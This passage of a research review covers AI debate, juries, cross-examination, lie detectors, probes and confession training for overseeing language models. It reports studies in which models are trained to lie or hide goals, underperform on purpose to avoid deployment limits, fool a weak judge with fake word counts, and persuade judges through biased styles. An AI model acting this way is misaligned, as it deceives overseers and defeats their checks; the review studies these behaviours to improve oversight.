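At first, 38 judges in the debate group were right and 54 were wrong, so some of the group's gain could be luck, because random second guesses tend to bring accuracy back towards 50%. But such guesses would have produced about 1.4 corrections for each new mistake, and the actual ratio was nearly 5 to 1.

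The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Before reading anything, the debate group was ten points less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The final accuracies differ by nine points, which is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% also means that a developer who used these verdicts as rewards would reward the wrong debater more than four times in ten. People who started with the false general belief were still wrong more often than right. Using only confident verdicts would help somewhat. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges from several debate conditions, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. Confidence can also mislead. It rose most after consultancy, from 57 to 73, even though consultancy didn't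 improve accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether a debate changes beliefs about related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% accuracy of people who answered the debated question itself. However, the true difference between these two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The 58.4% was also not significantly better than chance, with p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests and about 0.14 without it, so the study doesn't establish that the benefit carries over.

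The answer key may also contain errors, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no domain expert checked them. For example, the key counts it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A well-informed judge could dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ, and would have been classed as wrong.

### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgements from models. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but this change was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Three other proprietary models did not change significantly, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

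The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements, with weaker models, which do not. But every proprietary model, including the one that got worse, was much more accurate after the debate than the people were. These models probably knew most of the facts from training, so they had less to learn from it. A developer who only wanted right answers to these questions would have done better to ask one of the models directly than to show a person a debate. Debate is meant for questions on which the developer can't trust a model's answer, and this experiment simulates that situation only for the judge.

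The researchers gave model judges false beliefs by instructing them to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When the judges were assigned the false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how easily evidence persuades it.

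### Beliefs about a public controversy

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had access to relevant sources.

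Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the second figure was not significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage was smaller for sceptics because their accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy, while the mainstream group's fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

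A single adviser could move judges toward or away from the right answer. In the 223 sessions where the consultant contradicted the judge's first answer, judges gave up a right answer 71 times and a wrong one 62 times. Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the score after consultancies.

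General beliefs predicted accuracy much less here than in the experiment on science and technology. Before the debates, the mainstream and sceptical groups were almost equally accurate, at 64.2% and 62.0%. Even a firm believer in masks could easily misjudge one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The study therefore shows that debate can help people on both sides of a controversy, but provides less evidence about whether it can overcome a false belief that bears directly on the question.

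Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. In the experiment on science and technology, models were much less accurate on average when assigned beliefs, so such profiles may not help in general.

### Trust in the model's own answer

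A judge may also have a prior belief about the model. Someone who knows that a model is usually right has a reason to accept its answer before checking anything. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this explains the apparent success of assisted evaluation.

In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. A later reanalysis weakens the evidence this seemed to give that people could question a model and catch its mistakes. Conversations about the factual questions were shorter when they ended in a right answer, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for wrong answers, and people did best when they sent no messages.

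Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model has a 70% chance of being right on any question. This strategy gives an accuracy of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82%, higher than the model's 70%, even if the person catches no mistakes in the model's reasoning. The strategy adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question the person can. The reanalysis is only suggestive, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and the pattern did not appear on questions about long stories.

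In a new experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. In surgery or contract law, that is often not a good reason for confidence, because a non-expert can't expect to find the contradiction in 20 minutes.

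GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the participants finished at 73% or 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer, but these did not help. When the answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Everyone saw the model's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done without it.

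The problem could also affect debates in which one model proposes a solution and another criticises it, because the judge knows which answer the model gave and may favour it for that reason. Assigning sides to the debaters can hide this from the judge. Recchia and colleagues also knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. The experiments on technology and COVID-19 did not test this, because they made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time.

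### The same case in a different style

Nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to exploit human weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues found that their debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. A debater trained to win might behave differently, as the critic in the DeepMind experiment did when it began writing in bold and capital letters.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far such tactics work on people. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had thought guilty. The researchers then rewrote the arguments of either the correct or the incorrect debater in one of four styles, which relied on early framing, faulty logic, technical language or extra length.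 Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for being right.

The styles shifted judgements towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). This is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used the altered style and how often they chose it when its opponent did, so rates of 58.6% and 41.4% would give a shift of 8.6 points. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study supports an effect of the four styles together without showing which of them work.

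The selection of debates probably inflated the effect. Six models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. So 8.6 points is a poor estimate of how much style matters in ordinary debates. But a debater trained against model judges would go through a similar selection, and the result suggests that what persuades models can also persuade people.

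Some of the effect may not be due to style. The longer arguments, which had the largest estimated effect, also added a supporting reason. More importantly, the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was still replying to the original version and could not point out the padding or faulty logic. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these arguments, but it doesn't test whether an opponent who could respond to them would protect the judge.

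It's also unclear how much the shift would reduce accuracy, because two copies of a model trained together might well learn the same style, which would largely cancel its effect. A style that helps the wrong side more than the right one is the greater danger, and the combined estimate doesn't show whether these styles did that.

People chose the right suspect 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order appears to have a larger effect than style, but the culprit's accuser always went first in two of the stories and always went second in the other two. The difference may only mean that two of the mysteries were easier.

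Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side's arguments had been altered. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Among participants who explained their choice, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Asking judges to check the evidence behind each accusation might therefore help, though nobody has tested this in these debates.

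### Juries as a remedy

If one judge's biases can decide a debate, one remedy is to use several judges. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could stop dishonest debaters from exploiting judges' systematic errors. The open questions in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda include whether it helps to pool verdicts, weight them by confidence or let judges talk to each other first.

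After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three to compare a simple majority vote with one weighted by confidence. For example, if two judges choose one statement with confidences of 40 and 45 and the third chooses the other with a confidence of 95, the first statement wins the majority vote but the second wins the weighted vote.

| General belief of most members | Majority vote, before → after debate | Weighted vote, before → after debate |
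|---|---|---|
| True | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| False | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All groups | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Weighted voting reached the highest accuracy of any method with human judges, but its lead over a simple majority amounts to two of the 72 groups. Most of the 19-point rise also came from the debates themselves. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, 58.6% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three such judges made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right with probability

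0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 = 0.628,

which is almost exactly what the simple majority achieved. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting makes a jury less accurate when its members are usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 44% of the time, their majority vote is right only 41% of the time. Consistent with this, groups in which most members held the false general belief remained below 50% accuracy after the debate, even with weighted votes.

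A persuasive style could cause the same problem. Suppose it raises each juror's chance of choosing the altered side from 50% to 58.6%, in line with the shift Liu and colleagues measured. A majority of three would then choose that side 62.8% of the time, so voting would increase the style's effect from 8.6 points to 12.8. Voting removes errors that differ between jurors but strengthens those they share, so a debater trained against a jury would learn to look for shared errors.

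Letting jurors talk to each other did not improve their accuracy either. After they discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two language models raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, which was not significant.

Panels of models give some evidence that diversity matters. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and those in the majority 5% of the time. Group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without a forced consensus, minority judges who had been told the truth gave up the right answer more often than misinformed ones adopted it. Discussion raised accuracy only in mixed-model panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic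 profiles, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models.

This result agrees with the argument for diverse juries, but it comes from discussion among models with assigned beliefs. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, and their debaters defended assigned statements instead of searching for claims that a particular jury would get wrong.

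## Questioning a model about its own answer

A jury gives a developer more verdicts but no new evidence. A judge with access to the model can get more evidence by questioning it. In debate, an opponent may cross-examine a saved copy of a debater to clarify what a statement meant. Without an opponent, the questioner must choose the questions and judge from the replies alone whether the first answer was wrong or dishonest.

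### Looking for contradictions

Suppose a model says that Mozart wrote an opera for Napoleon's coronation. An examiner asks when Mozart died, and the model answers 1791. The examiner then asks when Napoleon became emperor, and the model answers 1804. Both answers are true and neither mentions the opera, but together they rule it out. The examiner didn't need to know either date beforehand.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of questioning. An examiner model reads a claim and writes questions about it, and the model that made the claim answers them one at a time. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it calls the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, which happened in 9 to 15% of cases, the claim counts as rejected. In two of the three pairings, the same model played both roles, so the examiner had no extra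 knowledge.

The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The table shows the results for ChatGPT. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected. The last column shows the results for the majority verdict of three examinations.

| Dataset | Claims that were wrong | "Are you sure?" (precision / recall) | Examination (precision / recall) |
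|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19% | 82% / 25% | 87% / 76% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 80% / 18% | 85% / 81% |
| Natural Questions | 47% | 85% / 29% | 82% / 76% |
| PopQA | 54% | 78% / 36% | 87% / 84% |

When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT did not correct most of its errors. Cross-examination caught far more of them but still missed 16 to 24%.

The paper attributes much of this to the follow-up questions. Without them, GPT-3's F1 score for detecting wrong claims on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 came from three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored only 68.5. Repetition therefore seems to have mattered more than follow-ups on that dataset, though on PopQA follow-ups added about four points.

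Examination fails when a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, and in about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a wrong claim, the model had also answered some of the questions wrongly. One such claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. When questioned, the model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex, which is true of a cube. A model that consistently gave 1809 as the year of Mozart's death would pass the examination about the opera in the same way.

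A better examiner might have caught the error about the octahedron by asking how many edges and faces it has. If the answers had been correct (12 and 8), the examiner could have applied Euler's formula, by which vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2 for a solid of this kind. With the claimed 8 vertices, the result is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4.

### How much repeated questions can prove

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes when a person who questions a model can safely accept its claim. In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The person lists every requirement, including that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, they pick a requirement at random, ask the model for the relevant entries and compare these with the original records. They reject the claim as soon as one check fails.

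Each round has two error bounds. The first, *q*, is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule violates at least one, *q* is 1 − 1/*J*. The second bound comes from *c*, the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly, so they make a mistake with probability at most 1 − *c*. Together, these limit the probability that a false claim passes the round to

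1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person multiplies these limits over the rounds and accepts the claim once the product is no higher than a chosen level, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most that level, however the model adapts its replies. But the person may also reject a true claim if they make a mistake or the model cites the wrong record, and each extra round makes this more likely.

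Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time and the person judges correctly 98% of the time. A false claim then survives each round with probability at most 0.51, so five checks bring its chance of surviving them all below 5%. If the model always replies adequately, a true claim survives all five with probability at least 0.98⁵, or 90%. Now suppose there are 20 requirements, so that a check may expose a false claim only one time in 20, and the person is right 95% of the time. The limit per round rises to 0.9525, and the person needs 62 checks to reach the same 5% target. A true claim is then guaranteed only a 0.95⁶², or 4%, chance of surviving. Going through all 20 requirements once would be easier.

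The theorem doesn't require independent rounds, but both bounds must hold after any history, including one in which earlier checks missed the error. Shared errors violate this condition. As when one model checks a proof repeatedly, extra questions won't expose a false claim if all the model's other beliefs agree with it. A person who misunderstands the rule about overlapping sessions will also make the same mistake in every round.

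In the schedule example, the random choice of requirement and the fixed records justify the first bound. Cohen and colleagues' examiner makes up its own questions, so nobody knows how likely each one is to expose an error, and a series of consistent replies doesn't give a known level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult exam questions, with a model in place of the person. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

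### Catching a liar with unrelated questions

Consistency is a poor test of a model that lies on purpose, because the model can choose replies that fit its story. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when they asked it directly, so they asked it about other things instead.

After a suspected lie, the researchers ask the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Of these, 24 relate to lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Another ten are about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The researchers reset the conversation after each question so that one reply can't influence the next. A simple classifier then adds up the weighted replies and converts the total into a probability that the original answer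 was a lie. It learned the weights from GPT-3.5's lies and honest answers, and it doesn't need the correct answer to the original question.

This could work because a model told to lie tends to keep lying, and its replies to unrelated questions reveal that tendency. The classifier's scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in later replies. The scores stayed low when the researchers replaced an honest model's right answers with wrong ones, so the classifier wasn't just recognising false statements. It also raised false alarms about models that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so.

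Pacchiardi and colleagues measured how often the classifier ranked a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. On new topics, it scored above 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Without retraining, it scored 0.88 and 0.80 for two other models instructed to lie, and between 0.46 and 1.00 for five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie. It scored 0.76 when GPT-3.5 lied to achieve a goal, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog.

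The classifier did worse than chance, at 0.42, when a model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the model's replies raised this to 0.74. Detection got worse when the classifier's questions came after the model's explanation as well as its answer. The researchers could not explain why even meaningless questions worked across different models.

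### Later tests

These results did not hold up well on *Liars' Bench* (2025), a benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues that includes both lies that models were instructed to tell and lies they were trained to tell. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that asking unrelated questions and using activation probes both detected lies at close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

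Cooney and colleagues, at UK AISI, then ran their own tests with 50 unrelated questions and a new classifier for each model. When 31 open models were told to lie about trivia, the classifiers tended to detect lies better in the more capable models. The researchers also trained 13 models to hide something. One of these, which had learned that its user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French but denied having any information about the user's gender.

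The table gives median balanced accuracy. The first column covers lies on instruction by the models from which the researchers made the trained liars.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on simple statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Model reading the chain of thought | – | 0.82 |

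Training may not be the main reason that unrelated questions failed, because they also did little better than chance on models that had only been told to hide what they knew about the user's gender. A model that lies about one secret but is otherwise honest may have no general tendency to lie that these questions could detect.

The thresholds were also a problem. Cooney and colleagues set each one so that the detector flagged only 1% of ordinary answers. The first probe in the table ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy barely reflected this. The result for the model that read the chain of thought is probably too high, because the researchers kept only lies in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

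Direct questions now work much better with some large models. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked open models about lies the models had told in 12 settings. Qwen3-235B separated its lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 on the ranking measure, while small models did little better than chance.

All the models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that this is because a model playing a role avoids breaking character. However, the simplest direct question allowed only a one-letter reply, while the third-person version let the model reason first, which may explain some of the difference. The third-person version also doesn't require the model to know anything special about itself, because any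 judge could read the same transcript.

Training models to answer the direct question helped mainly with the kinds of lie used in training. For Gemma-3 models, the ranking score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those lies but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

### What a model believes

All these scores depend on labels that record whether a model believed what it wrote. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a reply containing at least one statement that the model believes to be false in that context. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

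- The context clearly establishes the fact. For example, a test report shows a failure, but the model writes that every test passed.
- The model states the fact when asked neutrally but denies it under pressure.
- The model could have done well in training only by learning the fact, as when researchers train it to pursue a hidden goal.

Each kind of evidence can mislead. A model may overlook a line in a long report, or its answer may change at random between the neutral question and the one that applies pressure. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review labels that were based partly on such changes, about a quarter of the labels changed. Pressure might also alter the belief, and a model trained to deny a goal may have learned only the words of the denial. Smith and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, the available facts may not be enough to determine what a current model believes.

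An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows how hard this is to resolve. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers as false, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model believes it has the goal only in its enterprise role. Alternatively, the probe may have missed the belief when the model was dealing with free users.

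Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in testing lie detectors. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on models whose lies they can expose in some other setting.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, label deception from the state of a game, without determining what the model believes. In a card game, a player counts as deceptive if it announces a rank that doesn't match its cards. But in a maze game, a guide counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that is not on a shortest path, even if it merely misread the map.

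### Rewarding a model for confessing

Training gives a model little incentive to admit a fault if the admission lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, the confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn a second one for admitting that it cheated.

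In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a judge that was also bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honest confessions might earn more reward than lying, even if the judge can be fooled. Suppose a false denial convinces the judge half the time. An honest admission earns more if the judge can confirm it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model can point to the exact trick it used. In a test with a deliberately weak judge, the model's answers fooled the judge increasingly often, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

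This reasoning is less convincing for subtle faults. If the judge nearly always accepts a report that nothing went wrong, a model gains little by confessing, and the judge would have to find the flaw itself. The word-count test doesn't cover this case, because a judge can easily confirm a wrong word count once the model admits it.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess averaged 4.4%. That figure appears to be a share of all answers, not just of those with violations. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

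Most of the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If the model that answered 128 in the puzzle about the secretary's letters believed its solution, it presumably would have had nothing to confess. Confessions can expose shortcuts that a model knows it took, but a developer still needs a verifier or critic to find errors the model doesn't recognise.

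A confession can also be incomplete. Barak and colleagues gave the model a reason to do badly on a test: a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After newer confession training, the model gave fewer full confessions on this test than before. In most of the missed cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to avoid the threshold. Leaving out the reason is the same kind of omission that makes a rationale unfaithful. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor also did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought.

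### Questions and activation probes

A probe of a model's activations might detect a lie that the model's replies don't reveal, but different lies may leave different traces. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on paired instructions to be honest or to deceive, then tested them on ten datasets, including some from Liars' Bench. A standard probe had an average ranking score of 0.689, and the best general probe scored 0.721.

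Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results. The largest gain was on lies told under pressure, where the standard probe scored 0.374 and one trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. They recommend choosing a probe for the specific kind of deception a developer is worried about, but this requires the developer to anticipate how the model will deceive.

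Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. After the model's answer, they added "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores when the reply was "Yes" and when it was "No". They tested this on eight models that denied having hidden goals, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. The median ranking score was 0.908, but the score was only 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics.

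Questioning did just as well here without a probe. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the lie, and the median score was 0.913. This method can detect lies even if the model denies all of them. If the probability of an admission is 2% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest answer, the model will nearly always write a denial, but the probabilities still distinguish the two cases. Probes were better at monitoring agents that secretly pursued a second task. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe for each agent caught more of the suspicious steps than this kind of self-report did.

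By design, the method does not target statements that are true but misleading. An agent that runs ten tests and sees three fail could report that seven passed. That report is true, so even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag it. A rationale that leaves out a hint can go undetected for the same reason, if every step it includes is true.

A well-chosen question can turn an omission into a false statement. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues took questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times and showed it an answer key with a different answer. They kept the replies that didn't mention the key and asked the model, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" If the model had switched its answer, "yes" was false.

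For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the probe and the model's own probabilities identified the switched answers almost perfectly. Part of this success may come from recognising wrong answers, because an answer that a capable model gives ten times out of ten is usually right. The question also named the answer key, so the researchers already knew which influence to ask about.
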